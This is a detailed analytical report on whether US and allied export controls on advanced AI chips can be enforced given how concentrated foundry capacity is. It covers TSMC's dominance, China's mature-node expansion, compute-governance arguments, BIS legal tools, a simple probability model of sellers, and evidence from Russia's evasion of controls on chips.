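# The enforceability of export controls on advanced chips, given where foundry capacity lies

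## Who makes chips, and why the most advanced come from so few firms

Export controls on advanced chips are government rules that ban, or require a licence for, foreign sales of the most powerful processors and the machines that make them. The United States has applied such rules to China since October 2022, mainly to slow the building of large AI systems there, and the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan have added their own restrictions. Whether officials can enforce such controls depends largely on who else can make the product. Very few firms can make the processors that train AI models, and the largest by far is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Dozens of firms in many countries make older kinds of chip, and China's share of that production is growing.

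### From a design to a server

Engineers at a company such as Nvidia or AMD design a chip in software, laying out a circuit of billions of transistors (tiny switches). They send the finished file to a manufacturer, a step called tape-out. The manufacturer uses the file to make a set of masks, which work like stencils for the chip's several dozen layers. It builds these layers on a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 millimetres (12 inches) across. For each layer, machines lay down a film of material, coat it with a light-sensitive resist, project the mask's pattern onto the resist, wash part of the resist away and etch the film beneath. An advanced wafer goes through a thousand or more such steps over about three months, in a factory called a fab.

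A saw then cuts the wafer into dies, pieces of silicon that each hold a complete circuit. The share of dies that work is called the yield. In the next step, packaging, a machine mounts the good dies on a base that connects them to external circuits. In most AI processors, the package holds one or more large logic dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, all on a layer of silicon with very fine wiring. Server makers put several of these packages on a board, and operators fill data centres with the servers.

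Nvidia, AMD and Apple design chips but own no fabs, so they are called fabless. A company that manufactures chips for such firms is called a foundry. TSMC is a pure foundry and sells no chips of its own. Texas Instruments and Infineon design chips and make many of them in their own fabs. Intel and Samsung are mixed cases, as the Czech technology site Cnews.cz explained in *Vzestup čipů z Číny* (2026). Intel makes its own processors, buys part of its production from TSMC and is trying to win outside customers for its fabs, while Samsung's foundry arm makes chips for both Samsung and other firms. Foundry rankings leave out most of what Intel makes, because most of it is Intel's own processors.

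### Nodes and light

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, with design rules and techniques that largely determine how densely a fab can pack transistors. The industry names nodes in nanometres (billionths of a metre), and a smaller number means a newer node. The number no longer measures any physical feature, and different companies' labels are not exactly equivalent. In common usage a mature node is 28 nanometres or older, though many counts include 22 nanometres, which is closely related to 28. Advanced logic starts at 16/14 nanometres, the threshold in the US rules, and the leading edge in 2026 is 3 and 2 nanometres.

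What a fab can print depends on its light. Optical engineers use a simple rule:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance between neighbouring lines in a repeating pattern. λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) describes how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k₁ is a process factor that cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, have an aperture of 1.35, and in practice print lines of about 38 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so a machine with an aperture of only 0.33 prints lines of about 13 nanometres. The tightest wiring on a 7-nanometre chip has a half-pitch of roughly 20 nanometres. EUV can print that in one exposure, while a fab with only DUV has to print the layer in several passes, called multi-patterning.

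EUV light is very hard to produce. A laser hits droplets of molten tin some 50,000 times a second, creating a plasma that emits the light. Because air and glass both absorb EUV light, it has to travel through a vacuum and be directed to the wafer by mirrors.

### Who earns the money

The usual measure of the foundry business is revenue. The figures below for the second quarter of 2026 come from *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), part of a quarterly ranking by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce.

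| Foundry | Headquarters | Revenue (US$ billion) | Share of world foundry revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Taiwan | 40.2 | 72.5% |
| Samsung Foundry | South Korea | 3.26 | 5.9% |
| SMIC | China | 3.0 | 5.4% |
| UMC | Taiwan | 2.18 | 3.9% |
| GlobalFoundries | United States | 1.79 | 3.2% |
| Hua Hong | China | 1.27 | about 2.3% |
| Tower | Israel | 0.46 | about 0.8% |
| VIS | Taiwan | 0.45 | about 0.8% |
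| Nexchip | China | 0.45 | about 0.8% |
| PSMC | Taiwan | 0.43 | about 0.8% |

The last five percentages are calculated from the revenues. The shares are of the whole market, so TSMC's share of the top ten's revenue alone is a little higher, at 75%. Counterpoint Research, another research firm, puts TSMC at 73% for the same quarter, up from 65% two years earlier, so concentration is still increasing. Samsung fell from 10% to about 7% over that time.

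TSMC's market share depends on how the market is defined. *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion* (Zeng, 2026), by an analyst at the research firm IDC, forecasts a share of only 44% for TSMC this year because it also counts chip packaging and testing firms, mask makers, and companies like Intel that manufacture their own chips. That definition is reasonable for sizing the industry, but the 72.5% is a better guide to who will make advanced chips that other firms design. If anything, 72.5% is too low, because it averages TSMC's share of new nodes with its much smaller share of old ones.

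### Who has the wafers

Measured in wafers, the newest nodes are a small share of capacity. SEMI (2025), the chip industry's trade association, forecast that capacity at 7 nanometres and below would rise from 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 1.16 million in 2026 and 1.4 million in 2028. It expected all 300-millimetre fabs together to reach 11.1 million in 2028, so the newest nodes would account for about one wafer in eight. Much of the rest is memory, for which SEMI (2026) projected 4.1 million wafers a month in 2026. Excluding memory, the newest nodes would make up roughly a fifth of the total.

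TrendForce's most detailed breakdown by country is for 2023, in *China, US Bolster Semiconductor Independence*, which TrendForce published in December of that year.

| Location of fab | All foundry capacity, 2023 | Capacity at 16/14 nm and below, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 46% | 68% |
| China | 26% | 8% |
| South Korea | 12% | 11% |
| United States | 6% | 12% |
| Japan | 2% | not given |

For the nodes of the EUV generation, 7 nanometres and newer, Taiwan's share was nearly 80%.

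China's 8% share covers all capacity at 16 nanometres and below, counted by the location of the fab, so it includes a 16-nanometre plant that TSMC runs in Nanjing. At 7 nanometres and below, China's share is far smaller. Reuters, in *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026), put current output of relatively advanced chips at less than 20,000 wafers in February, with a goal of 100,000 in one to two years. The trade site Tom's Hardware, in *Trailing-edge foundry roadmaps for GlobalFoundries, UMC, and SMIC*, also estimated about 20,000 wafers a month for the 7-nanometre lines of SMIC, China's largest foundry. That is under 2% of the world's capacity, which SEMI puts at 1.16 million.

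The third-quarter edition of SEMI's *World Fab Forecast* (2026), however, ranks China first among countries in installed capacity across all nodes in both 2026 and 2027. The consultancy Yole Group's *Status of the Semiconductor Foundry Industry 2026* (2026) put China at more than 26% of foundry capacity in 2025, while Chinese companies had about 6% of the revenue from selling chips. The three Chinese foundries in TrendForce's top ten together earn about 8.5% of foundry revenue.

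The gap between those capacity and revenue figures comes mostly from price. In 2025 SMIC took in $9.33 billion and shipped about 9.7 million wafers, counted as 8-inch equivalents, according to Tom's Hardware. That is about $960 each, or about $2,200 for the area of a 12-inch wafer. *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ*, in the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai, attributes 33% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026 to its 3-nanometre lines. The company's total revenue that quarter was $46.7 billion. Zeng gives the lines' target capacity as 165,000 wafers a month, so each wafer sells, very roughly, for upwards of $20,000. UMC can process more than 400,000 wafers a month on its older lines and earns about $2 billion a quarter from them.

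Wafer counts overstate China's strength in advanced chips, and revenue figures understate its strength in ordinary ones. The useful figure for export controls on AI processors is capacity at 7 nanometres and below, preferably broken down by owner as well as by country.

Ownership matters because the location of advanced chipmaking is changing faster than the set of firms that do it. TrendForce put Taiwan's share of advanced capacity at 71% in 2021. *U.S. to Hold Over 20% of Advanced Semiconductor Capacity by 2030* (TrendForce, March 2025) forecast that this would fall to 58% by 2030, with the United States at 22%. By December 2025, the forecast for 2030 was 55% for Taiwan and 28% for the United States, according to SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025). Much of the new American capacity is TSMC's, in Arizona, where the company has raised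 its planned investment to $165 billion. These fabs put some of TSMC's advanced production under a second government without adding a new supplier.

### Why so few firms remain

At the start of 2018, five companies outside China had a plausible route to 7-nanometre logic or its equivalent: TSMC, Samsung, Intel, GlobalFoundries and UMC. GlobalFoundries cancelled its 7-nanometre programme that August, even though it already had EUV machines at its site in Malta, New York, because its management had concluded that the node would cost too much for the number of customers likely to use it. AMD, the most important of those customers, took its 7-nanometre designs to TSMC. UMC also gave up on 7 nanometres that year. Its most advanced production node is still 14 nanometres, and its next, at 12, is a joint project with Intel that is scheduled to run in Intel's Arizona fabs from 2027.

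Both decisions look sensible given the cost of staying in. A single 2-nanometre fab costs more than $30 billion, by Yole Group's estimate, and could cost $50 billion within ten years. GlobalFoundries had revenue of $6.79 billion in 2025, so one such fab would cost more than four years' revenue. UMC's capital budget for 2026 is about $1.5 billion. TSMC spent $40.64 billion on plant and equipment in the first nine months of 2026, including $13.84 billion in the third quarter, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. It can afford this because its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, is about 66%.

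Money alone would still not put a new firm on level terms, since yield comes largely from practice. The simplest textbook model treats defects as specks that fall at random on the wafer. If D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre and A is the area of a die, the share of good dies is

Y = e^(−A × D)

A large AI die covers about 8 square centimetres, close to the most that a lithography machine can expose at once, and a wafer holds around 60 of them. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the yield is 45%, or 27 good dies. With 0.3, it is 9%, or about five. The wafer costs the same to process in both cases, so each working chip costs about five times as much at the higher defect rate. For a die of one square centimetre, typical of a phone chip, the yield drops only from 90% to 74%. Designers reduce the losses by building in spare circuits and selling partly faulty dies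 as lesser products, but large dies are still the hardest to make.

Engineers bring D down by repeatedly running wafers, finding out what made the bad dies fail and adjusting the machines. A foundry with many wafers in production learns faster than one with few. Its good dies then cost less, which attracts customers, and their orders give it more wafers to learn from. The early stage is expensive even for TSMC, which attributed a fall of 1.3 percentage points in its third-quarter margin mainly to the first expansion of 2-nanometre production.

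Switching foundries is also slow, because each foundry's process has its own design rules and library of ready-made circuit blocks. A layout drawn for TSMC needs a great deal of rework before Samsung can manufacture it. Cnews.cz describes a network effect in TSMC's favour, because design tools and licensed blocks are readiest for the most widely used process. Even at mature nodes, a new product typically takes nearly a year to go from tape-out to mass production, according to TrendForce's *Capacity Cuts and Surging Demand for AI Power ICs*.

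EUV machines come from a single supplier, the Dutch company ASML. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says researchers in Shenzhen have reportedly built a prototype with parts from older ASML machines. A prototype is a long way from a machine that runs all day in a fab. ASML's monopoly explains why a company without permission to buy from it cannot join the leading chipmakers simply by spending more. The main example is SMIC, which the United States put on its Entity List (organisations to which exports need a licence) in December 2020. The monopoly does not explain why TSMC is so far ahead of Samsung and Intel, which buy the same equipment.

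### Samsung and Intel at 2 nanometres

According to Yole Group, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel can still compete at advanced nodes, and all three aimed for volume production at 2 nanometres in 2026. TSMC was the last of the three to market. Samsung was shipping 2-nanometre products in the final quarter of 2025, according to Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026). Intel shipped the first volume of Panther Lake, a PC processor made on its comparable 18A process, at about the same time. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) dates the market arrival of Panther Lake and Samsung's Exynos 2600 phone processor to the first quarter of 2026, and forecasts no device with a TSMC 2-nanometre chip until the third.

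Being first has brought neither company much business so far. TSMC's 2-nanometre process first contributed revenue in the second quarter, when it made up 3% of the company's wafer revenue, and its share rose to 8% in the third. That 8% is worth more than $3 billion, about what Samsung's whole foundry arm earned in the second quarter. Samsung's problem is yield, and in mid-2026 Counterpoint Research still listed improving it at 2 nanometres as the foundry's major target. According to Zeng, Samsung does have a $16.5 billion long-term agreement with Tesla, orders for AI accelerators including Nvidia's Groq 3, and customers that make cryptocurrency mining chips. Intel's 18A output is, for now, nearly all Intel's own processors. Zeng reported in March that leading American companies in high-performance computing had begun to evaluate a later version of the process, a step well short of ordering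 chips.

Three firms can make leading-edge chips, and one of them makes most of those that outside customers buy. Rapidus, a Japanese company with heavy state support, may become the fourth. It is trying to go straight to 2 nanometres at a new site in Hokkaido.

### Why older chips come from many firms

SEMI's database lists 1,612 fabs and production lines worldwide, about 150 of them not yet in operation. The great majority are not leading-edge. The Congressional Research Service reported in *Section 301 and China* (2026) that mature-node chips made up 88% of all chips sold in 2023 but only 40% of sales by value. These chips are used in car brakes, power supplies, radios, displays and much military equipment.

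Old fabs stay in business because the owner has already paid for them. A chipmaker spreads the cost of a machine over several years in its accounts, and once those years have passed, a wafer costs little more than its materials, power and labour. A 15-year-old line can make money at prices that would cause heavy losses at a new one. Makers of mature chips also have little reason to move to newer processes, because smaller transistors don't help power chips handle high voltages or radio chips handle high frequencies.

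These firms sell specialised processes rather than small ones. Tom's Hardware reports that GlobalFoundries has a 22-nanometre technology for car radar and low-power devices, and a 45-nanometre one that most makers of 5G phone radios use. It also reports that UMC makes over 90% of the 28-nanometre driver chips for small display panels, so a market with many suppliers overall can have very few for a particular part.

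Building a fab for older processes costs much less than building one at the leading edge. UMC spent $5 billion on its newest fab in Singapore, which starts with a capacity of 30,000 wafers a month at 22 and 28 nanometres. GlobalFoundries spent $4 billion on one nearby that adds 450,000 wafers a year. Neither fab needs EUV machines. More than one company makes the older DUV machines, there is a large market for used ones, and many engineers know how to run the processes.

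Governments can also afford sums of that size. GlobalFoundries is expanding with more than $1.5 billion from the US CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises domestic chip production, and European and Japanese governments pay for fabs as well. China has gone much further. The Congressional Research Service counts over $150 billion in announced Chinese state funding, and China aims to meet 80% of its domestic demand from its own production by 2030. CSIS put the actual share for 2025 at about 30%.

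### How much of the mature market China has

Chinese fabs made 484 billion integrated circuits in 2025, up from 109 billion in 2015, according to *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade* (Wang, 2026). SMIC alone has recently finished or is building four large fabs, which together add about 340,000 wafers a month of capacity at 28 nanometres and older. TrendForce attributed nearly 70% of the current worldwide expansion in 12-inch mature-node capacity to Chinese foundries.

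Estimates of China's resulting share differ, mainly because each covers a different range of nodes. The most recent is from Lily Feng, president of SEMI's China branch. In March 2026 she put China at 37% of world capacity between 22 and 40 nanometres for that year and projected 42% by 2028, according to a Reuters report published by Inside Retail Asia as *How will China's chip growth reshape global retail supply chains* (2026). For mature nodes as a whole, the Congressional Research Service cites a TrendForce figure of 34% of production in 2024 and adds, using IDC data from that year, that China could pass 38% by 2030. DW's *China's chip ambitions shake up global tech industry* (2026) quotes an estimate of roughly 30% of the market for such chips from the Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy. CSIS gives a much higher estimate, about half of capacity, for a category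 that includes "commodity devices" as well as mature nodes. A little over a third seems the safest figure for 2026.

Forecasts of China's share of mature chip capacity have tended to be too low. In 2023 TrendForce first expected China to have 33% by 2027 (TechPowerUp, *China's Share in Mature Process Capacity Predicted to Hit 29% in 2023*, 2023). By December TrendForce had raised its forecast to 39%. If the 34% figure for 2024 is right, China passed the first forecast three years early.

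The expansion has lowered prices and SMIC's profits. The company reportedly cut its price for a 28-nanometre wafer by about 40% in early 2025, from $2,500 to $1,500, and its gross margin for that year was 21%, about a third of TSMC's. A firm that answered only to private shareholders would probably have built less. Demand has since caught up, partly because TSMC is shrinking its mature capacity and converting some of it to packaging for AI processors. SMIC raised prices by around 10% later in 2025, once its fabs were more than 95% full. Customers who lose their place at Taiwanese foundries have been moving some orders to Chinese ones, which also gives Beijing something to withhold in a trade dispute.

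Most of SMIC's growth, though, is in China, which accounted for 90.8% of its sales in the third quarter of 2026, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* in the state newspaper Global Times. Those sales pay for engineers and equipment that are also useful for making chips more advanced than 28 nanometres. Several experts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that up to 80% of the technology overlaps between one node and the next.

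## Why the number of suppliers matters to enforcement

To keep a product from a particular buyer, a government has to stop every seller that could supply it. Advocates of "compute governance", the use of computing power to regulate AI, rely heavily on the fact that so few companies make advanced chips.

### The compute-governance argument

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), by 19 authors from OpenAI, universities and research institutes, gives the standard version of the argument. It starts with what a developer needs to build an AI system: data, algorithms, computing power and skilled people. Datasets and algorithms can be copied and shared at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict RSA, an encryption algorithm. A chip, by contrast, is a physical object, and nobody else can use it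 while one user occupies it.

The paper then names four properties that make computing power governable. The first is detectability. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 processors draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and only about 140 data centres of the largest class, above roughly 100 megawatts, existed in 2023. However, an owner could build underground, and a satellite image of a data centre does not show whether the machines inside are training AI. The second is excludability. Users must either own chips or rent time on them, so whoever holds the chips can shut others out. The third is quantifiability. Officials can count chips and multiply by a measured speed, which lets them write a rule as a number. The fourth is the concentration of supply in TSMC, ASML and Nvidia. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre processor design.

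Advanced chips are easy to detect, withhold and count, which lets a government write a rule and check it. The concentration of supply determines how many firms have to obey that rule. Steel is also easy to detect, withhold and weigh, but mills in dozens of countries sell it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares chips with nuclear technology, where export controls have a much longer history. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three.

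Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the same facts for a different purpose in *The Closing Window*. He wants governments to keep the option of halting advanced AI development worldwide by agreement. His scheme would ban training runs above a set size and gather all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. Inspectors would need to know where new chips go, which is feasible while a handful of fabs make nearly all of them. He therefore wants to preserve this concentration, and recommends export controls on chipmaking equipment so that fewer states acquire the ability to make AI chips.

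Sastry and colleagues themselves raise an objection to that recommendation: a country that cannot buy chips has more reason to build its own supply chain, and if it succeeds, it ends the concentration that made denial possible. The strength of this objection depends on what China would have done anyway. The Chinese government adopted its plan for a world-leading chip industry in 2014, eight years before the main US controls, so the plan was not a response to them. But the controls probably did bring Chinese chipmakers more customers. A Chinese AI company that would have preferred Nvidia's processors now has a reason to buy Huawei's, and those orders give Chinese fabs the practice they need to improve yield.

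Better algorithms also weaken chip controls. They reduce the computing power needed for any given level of ability, so a fixed limit on chips denies less each year. Barnett cites estimates of this reduction that range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Sastry and colleagues argue that whoever has the most computing power will still build the most capable systems, as long as larger training runs keep producing better results. Their argument supports controls meant to keep a rival behind, but it is a much weaker case for controls meant to prevent anyone from gaining a particular dangerous ability.

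### The legal tools

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, require a licence for exports from the United States, re-exports between two foreign countries and transfers inside a foreign country. Officials judge applications under a published policy, such as a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or case-by-case review. They can approve an application even under a presumption of denial.

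The Entity List requires suppliers to get a licence before selling to a named buyer, but it does not ban the sales. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS reportedly approved licences worth over $100 billion for suppliers to Huawei and SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021. Huawei was on the list throughout that period, and SMIC from December 2020. The list also applies only to the companies it names, so it does not cover a legally separate subsidiary that BIS has not named. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule to cover foreign companies that are at least 50% owned by listed parties. Stakes are combined, so two listed firms owning 30% and 20% of a company would bring it under the rule, according to the National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*. BIS suspended the rule that November and has now extended the suspension to 10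 January 2027, matching the extension of the trade truce between Washington and Beijing.

The foreign direct product rule applies US law to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. Without it, US export controls would not reach a chip made in Taiwan for a Chinese customer. BIS used the rule against Huawei in 2020 and extended it to advanced chips in October 2022. Because every advanced fab uses American machines, a wafer that never enters the United States still falls under US law. Concentration among equipment makers therefore gives the US government legal authority over foundries.

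BIS can also write to a single company and tell it that certain goods or customers now need a licence, without public rulemaking. It sent such letters to the makers of chip-design software in May 2025 and withdrew the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms. This method suits concentrated markets because a few letters can cover nearly all advanced design software, whereas no agency could write to every electronics distributor in Asia.

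All of these tools depend partly on what the seller knows. An exporter is generally liable for a forbidden end use only if it knew about that use or ignored warning signs, which BIS calls red flags. Sellers who ask few questions are therefore hard to prosecute, and there will be more of them when there are more suppliers.

The Congressional Research Service lists the main US rules up to September 2025. The largest changes since then are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) and *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

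| Date | What BIS did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences to sell China advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, and extended the foreign direct product rule to cover such chips |
| October 2023 | Tightened the chip thresholds and extended licensing to more than 40 destinations and to Chinese-owned companies anywhere |
| December 2024 | Added high-bandwidth memory and more equipment, and put 140 organisations on the Entity List |
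| January 2025 | Made foundries check who is behind an order, and published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule, which it never enforced |
| August 2025 | Approved Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 for China, with 15% of the proceeds going to the US government |
| September 2025 | Issued the Affiliates Rule, now suspended |
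| January 2026 | Moved some chip exports to China from presumed denial to case-by-case review |
| November 2026 | Restricted chips for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, required licences for five more countries and limited the ways foundries can clear an order |

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) fairly describes the expansion of controls since 2022 as "in fits and starts". Some of the reversals also depended on concentrated supply. According to the Federal Register text of the January 2026 policy, an exporter seeking a licence must show that the order will not take foundry capacity away from American customers. Its shipments of the product to China and Macau must also not exceed 50% of its shipments for use in the United States. Officials can impose terms like these on Nvidia because a buyer it refuses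 has few other suppliers.

### A simple model of sellers

Suppose that a banned buyer approaches n sellers, and that each of them would supply it with probability p, whether through greed, carelessness or deception. If the sellers' decisions are independent, all of them refuse with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The buyer therefore finds at least one supplier with probability

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance that any one seller supplies | 1 seller | 3 sellers | 6 sellers | 50 sellers |
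|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 6% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 26% | 92% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 74% | over 99.9% |

The 5% is an illustration, since nobody has measured p, and it matters less than how quickly the result changes along each row. With 50 sellers, a regulator would have to cut p from 5% to 0.3% to keep the buyer's chance of success at 14%, the same as with three sellers. At 5%, a determined buyer could obtain Belfield's most widely made nuclear good, which has 59 manufacturers, 95% of the time.

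Real sellers are not independent. They all follow the same rules, so a gap in the rules opens every door at once. After October 2022 Nvidia reduced the speed of the links between its processors from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the altered versions, the A800 and H800, to China legally for a year. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its AI model. If q is the chance that such a gap exists, then

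P = q + (1 − q) × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

With q at 10% and p at 5%, the buyer succeeds 14.5% of the time with one seller, 23% with three and 93% with fifty. Good drafting matters most where supply is most concentrated, because the gap almost triples the buyer's chance of success with one seller but barely changes it with fifty.

Each refusal by a seller also makes the goods scarcer, so the buyer offers more and p rises for the remaining sellers. Enforcement lowers p. A large fine for one company deters the rest, and an agency with a fixed number of investigators can watch three firms far more closely than fifty. Because this closer monitoring lowers p when n is small, concentration helps enforcement more than the formula suggests.

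The exponent is the number of attempts, which can exceed the number of sellers because a buyer can approach the same seller many times under different names. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, at least one of twenty independent attempts will succeed 64% of the time, even with only one seller. Huawei did something like this when, according to the Congressional Research Service, it used other design firms to get its Ascend AI chips made at TSMC. A monopoly supplier gives much less protection than the first column of the table implies if it cannot tell when different customers are acting for the same buyer.

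When one company makes nearly all advanced chips, the controls are also politically vulnerable, because a single decision in Washington can release nearly all of the supply. The approval of the H20 in August 2025 helped Chinese buyers more than years of sales through a careless distributor could have.

### Concentration belongs to a stage

A chip may pass through packaging plants, server makers, distributors, resellers and cloud companies in several countries between TSMC and its final user. Some of these steps have only one seller and others have hundreds, and a buyer will try wherever it expects to succeed most easily. If a buyer has a 14% chance of getting chips from three foundries and a 92% chance of getting them from fifty resellers, its overall chance is about 93%, so strict checks at the foundries make little difference.

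Foundry controls deny access to made-to-order manufacturing, which no reseller can supply. A reseller can pass on an Nvidia processor, but it cannot manufacture a chip that Huawei has designed. Foundry controls therefore affect a country's own chip designers, while controls on resellers affect buyers of finished chips. The two need separate enforcement, and success in one is little evidence of success in the other.

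Quantity also matters, because the formula counts a sale of any size as a success, and a few sales would not supply a large data centre. Suppose each of the fifty resellers has a 5% chance of agreeing to sell, and each one that agrees delivers 200 chips. Two or three would be expected to agree, giving the buyer about 500 chips. The 20,000-chip cluster in Sastry and colleagues' example would take 100 such deliveries, which would require approaching about 2,000 resellers at the same odds. Repeat orders from a reliable smuggler would reduce that number, which makes it urgent to close a route once it is known.

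Barnett concludes that governments will find it considerably easier to track newly made chips than those already sold. Scher and Thiergart (2024) reach a similar view in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They would have inspectors follow chips from the fab onwards instead of searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and developers may learn to train one system across many small sites.

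Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that export controls assume that, after a chip is sold, officials can check who uses it, notice when it is diverted through a third country and stop a banned company from renting it. A licence alone does not enable them to do any of this. Meters built into the chips might help, but Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years before enough chips carry them. He expects the present concentration of manufacturing to weaken over roughly the same period.

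For now, BIS mostly deals with the later stages country by country. The November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. It exempts most shipments to subsidiaries of American companies.

### Ordinary chips bound for Russia

The model predicts that controls on a widely sold product will mostly fail to keep it from their target. Russia provides a test. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Japan and other allies restricted sales of electronics to Russia, including ordinary chips like those in washing machines and factory controllers. In a September 2022 speech quoted in Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production*, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said such controls could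 impose costs on an adversary and over time "degrade their battlefield capabilities".

For *Silicon Lifeline* (2022), the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, examined 27 Russian weapons and other military systems, many recovered from the battlefield. It found at least 450 kinds of foreign-made component, most of them from American companies. This proves that Russia depended on foreign parts, but not that it evaded the controls, since a missile fired in the summer of 2022 contained parts bought before the war. Weapons recovered later are better evidence of evasion when a part's date code shows that it was made after the controls began.

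*Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024), by the KSE Institute at the Kyiv School of Economics and an international group of sanctions experts, used Russian customs data to track imports of what it calls battlefield goods, which include chips along with other electronics and parts. Russia imported nearly $9 billion of these goods in the first ten months of 2023, only about 10% less than before the sanctions. The study also traced 95% of about 2,800 foreign components found in Russian weapons to companies based in the countries that had imposed the controls.

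Chips reached Russia through intermediaries. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei studied Russian customs records of large chip shipments between the invasion of Ukraine and the end of 2022. About 70% of the more than 3,000 transactions involved American brands, and sellers in Hong Kong or mainland China, many of them small trading firms, had shipped roughly three-quarters of those. Turkey and the United Arab Emirates were other important transit countries. The manufacturers had mostly stopped selling to Russia directly, but distributors all over the world already had their chips in stock.

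Economists at the Bank of Finland's Institute for Emerging Economies found in Chinese export statistics that controlled goods going to Russia cost nearly 90% more in 2024 than in 2021, while the same goods cost about 10% more elsewhere. Russian buyers were therefore paying roughly 70% more than they would have if their prices had risen at the same rate as everyone else's. These average prices can mislead if Russia also switched to better or worse models within a category, and they cover far more than chips.

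The KSE figure measures value, so higher prices also affect what it implies about quantity. If prices had risen by half, a 10% fall in value would mean a 40% fall in quantity. The controls on ordinary electronics worked like a heavy tax. They imposed costs, which was one of Sullivan's aims, but a missile needs only a few dozen or a few hundred cheap chips, and an army will pay almost any price for them.

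The Russian processor designers Baikal Electronics and MCST, which designs the Elbrus line, relied on TSMC to make their main products, and TSMC stopped supplying Russian customers soon after the invasion. Russia's best fabs worked at around 90 nanometres, several generations behind. Traders in Hong Kong could not fill the gap, because they could resell finished chips but could not manufacture the companies' designs. This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in this field, because Russia kept buying widely distributed chips in the same months that it lost the ability to have its own made.

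The comparison is imperfect because other foundries also make 28-nanometre chips, the generation of several of these processors, so TSMC was not the only supplier. The cost of redrawing a design for another foundry helped protect the control. It also helped that the other foundries used American equipment and faced the same threat from Washington, so their refusals were correlated with TSMC's.

AI processors fall between the two Russian cases. Very few companies make them, and buying enough to be useful costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but they leave the factory as finished goods that resellers can sell on. Their high price also makes smuggling them more profitable than smuggling microcontrollers.

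### New fabs in allied countries

Some leading-edge production is moving from Taiwan to the United States, but TSMC's fabs in Arizona do not increase n, which in the model counts the companies that decide whom to supply. The move is therefore not the diffusion that Barnett warns against. If anything, it makes the controls legally simpler to apply, because a chip shipped from Arizona is an ordinary US export and BIS can control it without the foreign direct product rule.

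Rapidus in Japan would be a fourth leading-edge foundry. If each foundry had an independent 5% chance of supplying a banned buyer, adding Rapidus would raise the buyer's chance of finding a supplier from 14% to 18.5%. A new foundry short of customers may also be less choosy about buyers than an established one. If Rapidus had a 20% chance of supplying the buyer, the buyer's total chance would be 31%. However, the Japanese government has paid for much of the company and can watch a single site closely, so the lower total seems more realistic.

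Europe adds little at this level. The fab that TSMC and its European partners are building in Dresden is for older processes, from 28 down to 12 nanometres, and Intel cancelled its planned leading-edge site in Magdeburg in 2025. Intel's plant in Ireland uses EUV machines, but Intel is already one of the three firms at this level.

Building fabs in more countries gives more governments a say over export controls. A control that once needed the United States and Taiwan to agree will increasingly need Japan's agreement as well, and allies do not always want the same restrictions. The United States keeps a strong position in such disputes because the new fabs, like the old ones, depend on American tools and ASML's lithography machines. Governments are paying for the new fabs mainly to reduce the damage that a war or blockade around Taiwan would do to the world's chip supply.

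Barnett suggests that, at a minimum, equipment should go only to places likely to comply with a future system of checks. Arizona and Hokkaido easily meet that test. Expansion in China does weaken control, because SMIC will supply Chinese buyers whatever Washington decides. For those buyers p is already 1, so the number of other sellers affects how many advanced chips they can get, how good the chips are and what they cost, but no longer whether they can get any.

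## Drawing the line between controlled and uncontrolled chips

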